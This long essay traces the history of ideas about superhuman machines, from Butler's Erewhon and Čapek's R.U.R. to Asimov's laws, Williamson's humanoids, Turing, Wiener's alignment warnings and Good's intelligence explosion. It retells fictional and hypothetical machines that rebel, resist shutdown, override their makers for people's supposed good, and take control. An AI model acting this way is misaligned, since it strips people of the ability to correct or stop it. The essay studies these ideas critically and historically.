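# Superhuman machines in science fiction and in AI research, and what machines learn from human text

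## What the terms mean and which stories came first

The idea that machines might surpass human beings is older than the computer. It appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, a Czech play in 1920 and American magazines in the 1930s. From the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers treated it as a question about real machines, and by the 2020s several companies had said they aimed to build such a machine. Where did the idea come from, and did novelists or scientists do more to shape it?

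The AI systems of the 2020s learn from vast amounts of human writing, including stories about dangerous machines and researchers' warnings about them. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether these stories and warnings change how the systems behave.

### The modern terms

Writers use *strong AI* in two senses. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, a claim he rejected. In popular use it means a machine with general ability at or above the human level. This second sense concerns only what the machine can do, so whether such a machine has a mind would still be an open question.

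*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Definitions differ over which tasks count and which people the machine is compared with. *Superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

Today's chatbots are built on a *language model*, a program that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. The *corpus* is the text they train it on. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. In *post-training*, the engineers turn the model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, such as answering questions and declining certain requests.

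*Alignment* means that an AI system has the goals and behaviour its makers or users intend, and *misalignment* means that it doesn't. An aligned system need not be kind, since a weapon that does exactly what its makers intend is aligned with them.

### Butler and the machines as successors

None of this vocabulary existed in 1863, and Samuel Butler took his from biology. He was a young Englishman working in New Zealand, where he had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it came out. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, begin their survey of early writing on evolving machines with the letter he sent to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". (They searched mainly in English, so someone may have got there earlier in another language.)

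In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler argued that machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants, from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, beside the animal and the vegetable, in which usefulness to man takes the place of natural selection. People were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler supposed that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to the human race. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

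Butler didn't expect these successors to revolt. He thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than in his present wild state. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. This makes the interests of the two races inseparable, but only until machines can reproduce without us. He nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that our servitude had already begun.

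It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. Two years later he sent The Press a second letter in which, as Taylor and Dorin describe it, machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species that uses them. He later worked both views into his novel *Erewhon*. In a preface of 1872 he denied that the book's machine chapters made fun of Darwin, whom he admired. He called them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said they fitted another book, which he declined to name. So Butler, who first set out the argument at length, seems to have regarded it at least partly as a clever fallacy. Darwin's papers, now in Cambridge University Library, include a printed copy of *Darwin among the machines*, and the British mathematician Alan Turing later invoked *Erewhon* when he considered where thinking machines might lead.

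In *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator finds an unknown country behind a mountain range. Some five hundred years before his visit, a treatise had set off a civil war over machinery, which is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry during the war and invented several more. After they won, they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineering books. The narrator translates long stretches of the treatise.

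In the treatise's opening chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, its fictional writer is alarmed by how fast machines are changing, not by any machine that exists. He wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can, though he admits that they are harmless. He responds to the suggestion that man's moral influence will keep machines in order by saying he doubts it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

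He then takes up two objections. One is that machines can never be more than servants, because people scrap any machine that stops being useful. He answers that machines gain power over us by serving us. Those who use the best machinery prosper and those who refuse it fall behind, so each person has reason to improve the machines, whatever this does to people in general. "They serve that they may rule," as Butler has him put it. He thinks that if people lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks, so he recommends destroying only as many machines as people can spare.

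The other objection is that machines have no reproductive system. He answers that red clover has none either, unless we count the humble bee that fertilises it, and that people may play the same role for steam engines. He adds that it does not matter that no engine ever built another engine, because a complicated machine is like a city, and each of its parts has its own breeders.

The biology here is loose, and the claims about what machines want are looser. The economic half of the argument holds up better. Competition between people drives the process, so no machine needs a will or a grudge. According to the treatise, machines bear man no malice for scrapping them so long as he builds better ones.

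Butler was not alone, and not everyone who took up the idea was a novelist. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, read a paper called *Ye Machine* to a discussion club in Cambridge. According to Taylor and Dorin, Marshall described a device with sensors and a brain of wheels joined by bands. The band between two wheels tightened whenever they turned together, so the device learned by association. He also supposed that it might make others like itself, with slight accidental variations on which natural selection would act. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone who did not hear it. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot wrote a dialogue on the same theme. When her narrator is asked where such ideas came from, he answers that they seem to be flying around in the air like germs. The theory of evolution had prompted all three writers,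 but only Marshall treated the subject as science.

### What Čapek's robots want

The word "robot" came into English through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair translated in 1923. Čapek's robots are made from a chemical substitute for living matter, not metal. A factory on an island mixes them in vats and sells them as workers for $150 each. Their designer, young Rossum, reasoned that a petrol engine should not have tassels, so he left out everything in a human being that doesn't help with the job.

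At first the robots want nothing. In the opening act the general manager, Harry Domin, orders his typist, a robot named Sulla, to the dissecting room to prove to a visitor that she isn't human. Sulla doesn't object. She explains that she would stop moving. Domin promises that within ten years the robots will make goods so plentiful that they have practically no price, and that people will then live only to perfect themselves.

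Two alterations undo this. Dr. Gall, the head of research, gives the robots a sense of pain, only to stop them from breaking their fingers in the machinery. Later he secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them because Helena, the visitor who is now Domin's wife, wishes they were more like people. One of the altered robots, Radius, smashes some statues and refuses to work. Helena offers to have him put in charge of other robots, but he declines, saying, "I want to be master over people." When Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, Radius's heart flutters, and Gall says he no longer believes Radius is a robot.

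A few hundred ringleaders are enough, since the robots far outnumber people and governments have already armed them as soldiers. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works. By then the formula for making robots is lost, and they face extinction as their bodies wear out. Over the course of the play, they go from wanting nothing, to wanting freedom from their masters and power over them, to wanting their kind to survive. People gave them these human wants, Helena with good intentions and Gall for industrial reasons.

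Standard Ebooks describes the 1923 English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* as slightly abridged. According to a Seton Hill University page on the play, Selver also merged two of the robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending.

Women in Čapek's play have stopped having children even before the revolt that people tend to remember. Gall thinks this is because robots have made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are ordering robots "like mad". He tells Helena that nobody has the courage to demand a halt because it is more convenient to let robots do the work. On his account, mankind would have died out even if every robot had stayed obedient.

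### Machines that care for people, and machines that design machines

The English novelist E. M. Forster had already written a story without a revolt, *The Machine Stops* (1909). In Taylor and Dorin's summary, people live underground while a worldwide Machine meets all their bodily needs. They devote themselves to ideas, and their bodies waste away. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus", but eventually the apparatus falls into disrepair and the whole civilisation collapses. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler, whose *Erewhon* contains the same worry that easy living among machines would reduce the human body to a remnant. Forster added the idea that an ordinary breakdown is fatal to people this dependent on machines.

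Writers for American magazines supplied the idea that later mattered most to researchers, that machines could design better machines. In *Automata* (1929), by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, machines stop needing humans to service them and plan their own offspring. John W. Campbell, who later became an influential magazine editor, described the process stage by stage in *The Last Evolution* (1932), more than a decade before the first electronic digital computers.

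Campbell's story takes place in the 2500s. Machines willingly do all productive work, and most people fill their time with games. The human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million, though no one has harmed them. Then invaders from another star arrive with a ray that kills all living things but leaves machines untouched. To save their makers, the machines put all of science into one new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 uses a half-formed intuition about the hydrogen atom from a human scientist, Roal, to build F-2, a smaller and far more capable machine. The work burns out F-1's generators. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because its own type is better, and dissolves it for material. It then builds a ruler machine, and finally a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home. This comes too late to save mankind, but Roal, one of the last two people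 alive, is content that "the machines will go on".

In the story, F-2's first attempt to create a being of pure force goes wrong. F-2 can't read the new creature's mind. The creature announces that it can exist alone and fires on its maker, and F-2 is able to destroy it only because F-2 still controls a much larger power plant. The second attempt turns out well, and the new being tells F-2 that it had once come "near destroying all things". Campbell doesn't explain why the first creation was hostile and the second benevolent, and the episode takes up only a few paragraphs. Still, he saw that a machine that builds something smarter than itself takes the same risk people take when they build the machine.

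Three years later, under the pen name Don A. Stuart, Campbell published a gentler and sadder version. In *The Machine* (1935), as Taylor and Dorin retell it, a human-like race on a distant planet builds a thinking machine and has it make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after all the people's basic needs. They lose their intelligence and civility, forget how to look after themselves, and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that its presence is bad for them and leaves.

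### Uprising or misspecified goal

By 1940, fiction had described machines that replace us, keep us as pets, let us decay, defend us to the last or abandon us for our own good. The picture that lasted was the *uprising story*, in which machines turn on their makers out of resentment, ambition or the wish to survive. Radius fits it exactly, and Campbell's hostile sphere fits it for only a paragraph or two.

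Researchers came to worry more about a *misspecified goal*, which is a goal that differs from what a machine's makers want, so that the machine causes harm by pursuing it competently, without malice. Suppose a hospital instructs a machine to shorten its waiting list, and the machine does so by removing patients from the list. It has followed the instruction without rebelling, but the instruction did not capture what the hospital wanted. A more capable machine will find more ways to follow an instruction without doing what its makers want.

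The early works come close to describing a machine with a misspecified goal, but they don't quite do so. Domin asks for cheap labour and gets it, and the birth rate falls to zero. In *The Machine*, the people of a planet get all the care they could ask for, and it ruins them. But Campbell's machine notices the harm and corrects it unasked, so it cares about what its makers would have wanted as well as the task they set. A machine with a misspecified goal doesn't care about that unless someone has managed to build it in.

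The two dangers also call for different precautions. Young Rossum's design, which leaves out pride, fear and the love of life, is a sensible precaution against an uprising because it gives the machines no motive to rebel. But it offers no protection against a misspecified goal, since a machine without feelings can still carry out the wrong instruction perfectly.

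## Asimov, Turing and Wiener on controlling a machine that learns (1942–1964)

Between 1942 and 1964, Isaac Asimov, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave different answers to how people would control a capable machine. Asimov, who wrote stories for magazines, imagined engineers building rules into it. Turing, a mathematician, wanted to educate it like a child, though he didn't expect the teacher to stay in control. Wiener, also a mathematician, thought the danger came from the purpose people give a machine, and he asked them to choose that purpose far more carefully.

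### Asimov's laws and the robot that ran in circles

Asimov was a chemistry student in New York when he began selling robot stories to *Astounding Science-Fiction*, which Campbell edited. He disliked the plot in which a robot destroys its maker. He reasoned that robot makers would build in safeguards, just as toolmakers put handles on knives. In "Runaround" (1942) he set these safeguards out as the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov credited Campbell with the laws, but Campbell said he had only picked them out of stories Asimov had already written.

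In "Runaround" the laws act like forces, so a strong push from the Third can hold off a weak pull from the Second. A conflict could not trap a robot that simply ranked the laws, because the higher law would always win. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to avoid roasting in the sun. They give the order casually, so its pull is weak. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that Speedy's makers had put extra emphasis on the Third Law because he was expensive. There is also a danger near the selenium pool, and it grows as he approaches.

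The pull of the order, O, is the same at every distance from the pool, while the push of self-protection, D(r), grows as the distance r shrinks. Speedy advances when he is far enough away that O is larger and retreats when he is close enough that D(r) is larger. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where D(r) = O, staggering as if drunk and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan. The engineers try to drive him home by adding to the danger, but this only widens the circle. Then one of them walks out into the sunlight, where his suit can't protect him for long. This brings the First Law into force at full strength, and Speedy stops circling to rescue him.

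Speedy has no faulty parts, and each decision behind his behaviour was reasonable. An owner would want an expensive robot to protect itself, and people do give orders casually. The trouble comes from the strengths of the laws, which are not part of their wording.

Asimov found other ways for the laws to go wrong. In "Liar!" (1941), written before he had set them out in full, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear and hurts them more. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers weaken the First Law because their robots keep dragging them away from mild radiation, and one of the altered robots hides from them. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that run the world economy apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and they quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them.

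Asimov later turned that last idea into the Zeroth Law, which ranks harm to humanity above harm to any person. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, dates the law to 1985. Nautilus calls it a doomsday clause, because a robot could use it to justify atrocities as serving the greater good. Nautilus also attributes the failures in the stories to the lack of an agreed definition of harm and to the difficulty a robot would have weighing harm to one person against harm to another.

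These stories are weak evidence about real rules, since Asimov needed laws that would fail in interesting ways and give his characters something to solve. His robots have the laws in their brains and can't choose to disobey them, but he never says how an engineer would get a machine to recognise a human being or an injury, which turned out to be very hard. Researchers who test written rules today have to start with that problem. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), whose benchmark is named ASIMOV, describes giving a model a "constitution", a text of rules, asking it whether an instruction is desirable in a given scene, and comparing its answers with people's. Unlike Asimov's robot Speedy, a model can read such a rule and still misjudge the scene.

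### Williamson's helpful machines

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Campbell published in 1947, machines called humanoids follow one instruction, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", rather than several that could conflict. They arrive in a small American town and soon put Underhill, a seller of cruder household robots, out of business by offering their services free. They cook, clean, drive and build better than anyone. Then they begin to take away things they consider dangerous, including kitchen knives, cars and most sports. They drug people who remain unhappy, or operate on their brains.

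Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discovery had led to a war that ruined his home planet, so he built machines that would never let people do such a thing again. He now tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, but they stop him and operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and believes he only imagined inventing them. Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, and is left with nothing to do but sit with folded hands.

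Sledge meant well, and the humanoids competently do what he told them to do. They bear nobody a grudge and want nothing for themselves, so the story comes much closer to describing a misspecified goal than anything Čapek or Campbell had written. Campbell's machine of 1935 noticed that its care was ruining people and left. The humanoids can't draw that conclusion because their instruction doesn't mention that kind of ruin. They also resist correction, although they have no wish to live. If Sledge shut down the central brain, people could hurt themselves again, so the instruction to guard men from harm requires the humanoids to protect the brain from him.

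Asimov's First Law has the same weakness. It forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so a robot that followed it strictly would also have to take away their kitchen knives. Asimov's robots don't do this, mostly because he wrote them with common sense about what people would put up with.

### Turing's pupil machine

Turing had worked out the theory of a general-purpose computer in 1936 and helped to design real ones after the war. In 1951 he gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed each week's guest talk. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)* lists the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi among the programme's regular members. Turing argued against the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He suggested starting with a fairly simple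 machine and educating it.

Turing's pupil is a machine with no hands or feet. A schoolmaster types remarks to it on a keyboard, and it types back. It spends much of its time on games such as chess and Go. Turing would not let the schoolmaster know how the machine works inside. The mechanic who built it may repair it, or return it to an earlier state so that the schoolmaster can repeat a lesson, but he may not teach it, because he could cheat by choosing lessons that produce a result he had planned.

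The machine's memory is a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it and every move in its games. It also keeps what Turing called indexes of experience, which might include an alphabetical index of words, with the times each had come up, and an index of patterns from the Go board. To decide what to do, the machine looks up features of the present situation in these indexes, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks how that turned out. If the precedents conflict, it can begin with a crude rule, such as following the majority, and may later work out a better rule from its own experience.

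All this requires the machine to tell a good outcome from a bad one, so Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would treat things that had regularly come with pleasure as desirable in themselves, and things that had come with pain as undesirable. It might learn to take the schoolmaster's angry remarks so seriously that he no longer needed the pain key.

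Turing also wanted a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that the machine would consult when it made choices. Two machines taught the same way would then turn out differently. An experimenter could fix some of the choices by hand to see how far the machine might develop. If he fixed ten two-way choices, a machine choosing at random would make the same ten about once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts.

Some of this is close to later practice. The two keys serve as the reward in what engineers now call reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward. In the post-training of chatbots, people's ratings of answers often serve as the reward. The machine also learns to value things that tend to come before pleasure, which corresponds to the estimates such programs make of future reward. The random tape lets the machine try choices it wouldn't have made from experience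 alone, and reinforcement learning also needs some source of variety.

Unlike Turing's machine, a language model keeps no dated list of what people have said to it in training. Training changes the numbers inside the model, and nobody can look up the sentence behind a given reply. The model first learns language by predicting a vast body of text written by many people, whereas Turing's machine would have learned from its own experience, with one teacher who knew it.

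The year before, Turing (1950) had put the same idea in a different form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing was content with chess as the test until Polanyi and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted on mastery of language in 1949.

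Towards the end of the paper, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter can think about which change to try. He added that reward and punishment alone would teach slowly, since each carries so little information. His example was a child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would be very sore by the end. The teacher would therefore also need to tell the machine things.

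Turing noted in the same paper that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this was a natural feature of a machine that learns, and it didn't worry him. But it limits education as a method of control, because the teacher can reward a good answer but can't see why the machine gave it.

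Turing proposed education as the quickest way to make a machine intelligent, and never claimed that it would keep the machine obedient. In the 1951 talk he said that once the method had started working, it would not take long for the machines to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

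### Whether Turing was joking

A forecast that machines will take over may make people suspect that the speaker isn't serious if its only reference is a satirical novel. Turing's contemporaries already suspected this of him. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a machine might write sonnets, though another machine would appreciate them better. The *British Medical Journal* told its readers that he probably didn't mean this to be taken too seriously.

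Later readers have disagreed about how seriously to take Turing's 1951 talk. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's main papers in 2004, called the ending "comic-strip stuff". In IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot described Turing's attitude to fears of runaway machines as gentle mockery with "a serious edge". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes his use of Butler as irony with a point. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* compares him with the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who used irony to put forward ideas that his contemporaries found shocking. By contrast, *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, counts Turing's 1951 talks among the early warnings by computer scientists.

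Turing's jokes were aimed at intellectuals. In a 1947 lecture he predicted that the "masters" who wrote programs would resist being replaced by machines and would defend their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". In 1950 his list of objections to thinking machines included the hope that they are impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful. He thought intellectual people were especially prone to this hope, since they value the power of thinking most. He didn't consider the argument worth refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. In the 1951 talk he again described intellectuals as afraid for their jobs.

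Turing made the prediction repeatedly, with and without a joke. In another BBC talk, in May 1951, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He put the danger "within the next millennium" if it came at all. His reasons don't depend on *Erewhon*, which depicts the result but provides no evidence for it. They are that machines don't die, that they can teach one another, and that a teacher can improve them faster than evolution improves animals.

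Turing seems to have meant the forecast and to have been much less alarmed by it than the people who quote it now. The only precaution he proposed was switching off the power, and he mentioned it only to say that our pride would still suffer. *TASRA* is right that he said machines would take control, but calling this a "warning" suggests that he wanted to prevent it, and there is little sign that he did.

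### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Wiener did want to prevent it. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in, so people can always step in and change what it does. That belief was why people had laughed at Butler. Wiener thought that Butler's machines had only had power, whereas the new ones could also think and communicate to some degree.

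His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that IBM had developed. The simplest program of this kind gives each possible move a score,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some feature of the position, such as pieces gained or the freedom to move, and each w is the weight the programmer gives to that feature. It then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick for ever. A learning program stops from time to time and goes over the record of past games. It looks for the weights that would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the machine could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

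Wiener granted that people can in principle understand anything a machine does, but argued that they may not understand it in time to control it. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake, and a machine that works much faster than its operators can finish the job before any of them has grasped what it was doing. An off switch is therefore not enough, since people also need information to decide when to use it. When a machine learns, they lose some of that information, because the programmer no longer knows how the machine arrived at its decisions.

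He then asked what happens when such a machine has slightly the wrong aim. Suppose a general staff wants a learning machine to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because a few real nuclear wars would kill everyone who could program it, and somebody would have to write the rules for who wins. If these rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". His peacetime example is a bottle factory whose owner sets it to maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

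The stories Wiener chose were tales of magic rather than robot fiction. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man receives a talisman that grants wishes and asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost at the door, and uses the last wish to send it away.

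Wiener had been thinking about this for at least a decade. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times*, which did not run it at the time. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines will do what we ask them to do, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

Wiener's case for the danger rests on the checkers program and on the difference in speed. The tales aren't evidence about machines, but they illustrate how the danger arises. Somebody states a wish, a power carries it out literally, and it is too late to take the wish back. Wiener therefore advises that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to interfere, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, cites Wiener's article as an early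 account of what people now call the alignment problem.

Wiener lists the *Arabian Nights* story of the fisherman and the genie among tales of literal-minded magic, but it is much more like an uprising story. The fisherman frees the genie from a sealed vessel and finds that it has vowed to kill him because it is angry at having been shut up for so long. Popular writing also mixed the two dangers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article for *Fortune*, listed the apprentice's broom with Frankenstein's vengeful monster and the androids of the science-fiction magazines.

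### What Samuel disputed

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September with what he called a refutation. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which it reaches by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he said, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

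The two men disagreed less about will than this suggests. In a paper of the early 1950s, Wiener wrote that the danger came from machines giving material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will". Samuel (1981), in comments he drafted on that paper, quoted the passage and called its conclusion still valid. The bottle factory could also bankrupt its owner without having a will.

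Wiener did give Samuel grounds to object, though, by comparing machines to slaves. He argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence don't go together, as when a clever Greek slave managed his duller Roman master. A slave has wishes of his own, so the comparison implies a motive that the rest of the article doesn't assume. A more modest reading is that an owner who wants a servant to use his judgement has to leave some decisions to him, and the better the servant's judgement is, the less the owner can check it. That argument doesn't require a rebellious machine, but Wiener didn't spell it out, and he went straight on to the catastrophe that Butler had foreseen.

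Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly over the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't gone in. Samuel was right that every move his checkers program made followed from its rules and its record of games, but Wiener was also right that nobody, including Samuel, could predict the moves. Samuel had himself reported in 1959 that the program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. In 1950 Turing had answered Ada Lovelace's version of the same objection, made a century earlier, by saying that machines often took him by surprise. Samuel conceded most of what Wiener needed when he wrote that a machine could have subsidiary intentions, derived from the programmer's. The trouble in Wiener's war game arises this way, when the programmer asks for a win on points and the machine derives a policy that ruins the country.

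Wiener argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to correct, and they have given it the wrong purpose, they should expect a disaster. Samuel traced the machine's purpose back to its programmer, but that doesn't show that the programmer can stop the machine in time. To answer Wiener, Samuel would have had to show that people could always keep up, or that nobody would put a machine in charge of anything that mattered unless people could keep up with it.

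Samuel assumes that people have a kind of will that no mechanism could have. His objection to believing in mechanical human beings wouldn't have troubled Turing, who thought that people are machines too. If Samuel's assumption is wrong, his contrast between human intentions and derived ones is much weaker. Wiener's argument about purposes doesn't depend on whether Samuel is right.

In 1981 Samuel still thought Wiener's followers were doing science a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". He thought that Wiener, who had died in 1964, had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that the fears had proved largely unjustified. Freethink, in a sceptical retelling of the exchange, agrees that the prophecies didn't come true. That is a fair verdict on Wiener's gloomier predictions, such as his 1960 claim that the dominance of the machine was coming "nearer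 and nearer". It is weaker evidence against his conditional argument, because few machines of those two decades both learned their own strategies and acted irrevocably. Samuel also observed that Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because he thought computers would always be far inferior to brains. By 1981 a million circuit elements on a single chip were in prospect, and Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He supposed that this would only have made Wiener more anxious.

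Wiener made his last statement on the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. The golem is a clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend, and Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. He told the story of the monkey's paw again. He also described people who admire machines partly because they can leave a dangerous decision to a machine and avoid the blame for it. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he wrote that intelligent machines might help us, but only by making supreme demands on our honesty and intelligence, and that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" in which our robot slaves wait on us. He didn't recommend destroying the machines or giving them laws.

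## Good's intelligence explosion and the film 2001 (1959–1968)

The checkers program that impressed Wiener improved its own play, but people had designed it and would design its successor. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, asked what would happen once machines did the designing. He also advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

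### From the 1959 report to the 1965 essay

In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, a machine made of artificial nerve cells, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to teach to recognise shapes. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Near the end Good supposed that somebody had spent perhaps $100 million building a machine good enough to design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He therefore said the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", though he didn't say how.

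Good also expected little warning, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be useless until it came close to a "critical size", after which the world would soon have a great many very good ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half (about 13 to 30 years).

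Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained why he thought the last stage of development would be short. The main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted the United Nations to control a single such machine eventually, but he wasn't worried if America and Russia each built one first, because the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other.

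The version people quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an essay Good finished in 1964. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would soon be far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

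The argument relies heavily on its definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at design, but this doesn't show that people can build such a machine. The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time. Large teams design computers, using tools that other teams have made, so a machine could outdo any single engineer without outdoing the whole industry. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could communicate so much faster than a human committee that many of them might act as one.

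Good did give a reason for expecting people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, in reply to B. V. Bowden. In August 1962 Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He had no evidence for that figure, which rests on the same intuition as the baby Newton, that the gap between an ordinary mind and a great one is small from an engineer's point of view.

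### The proviso and the science fiction

The essay opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". As Gizmodo has pointed out, people who quote Good usually leave out this sentence and the proviso about docility. Even *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), which examines the argument at length, ends its quotation just before the proviso. With both restored, Good sounds more like someone making a large bet than someone predicting doom or paradise. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, because the human race might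 become redundant.

The proviso is also a weaker precaution than the one Good proposed in 1959, which was for people to give the machines an aim. Now he wanted people to ask the machine for advice. They can rely on that advice only if the machine is already honest and willing to help, which is most of what they wanted to secure. Good also did not explain why the later machines, which no person would have designed, should be docile too. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, later objected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

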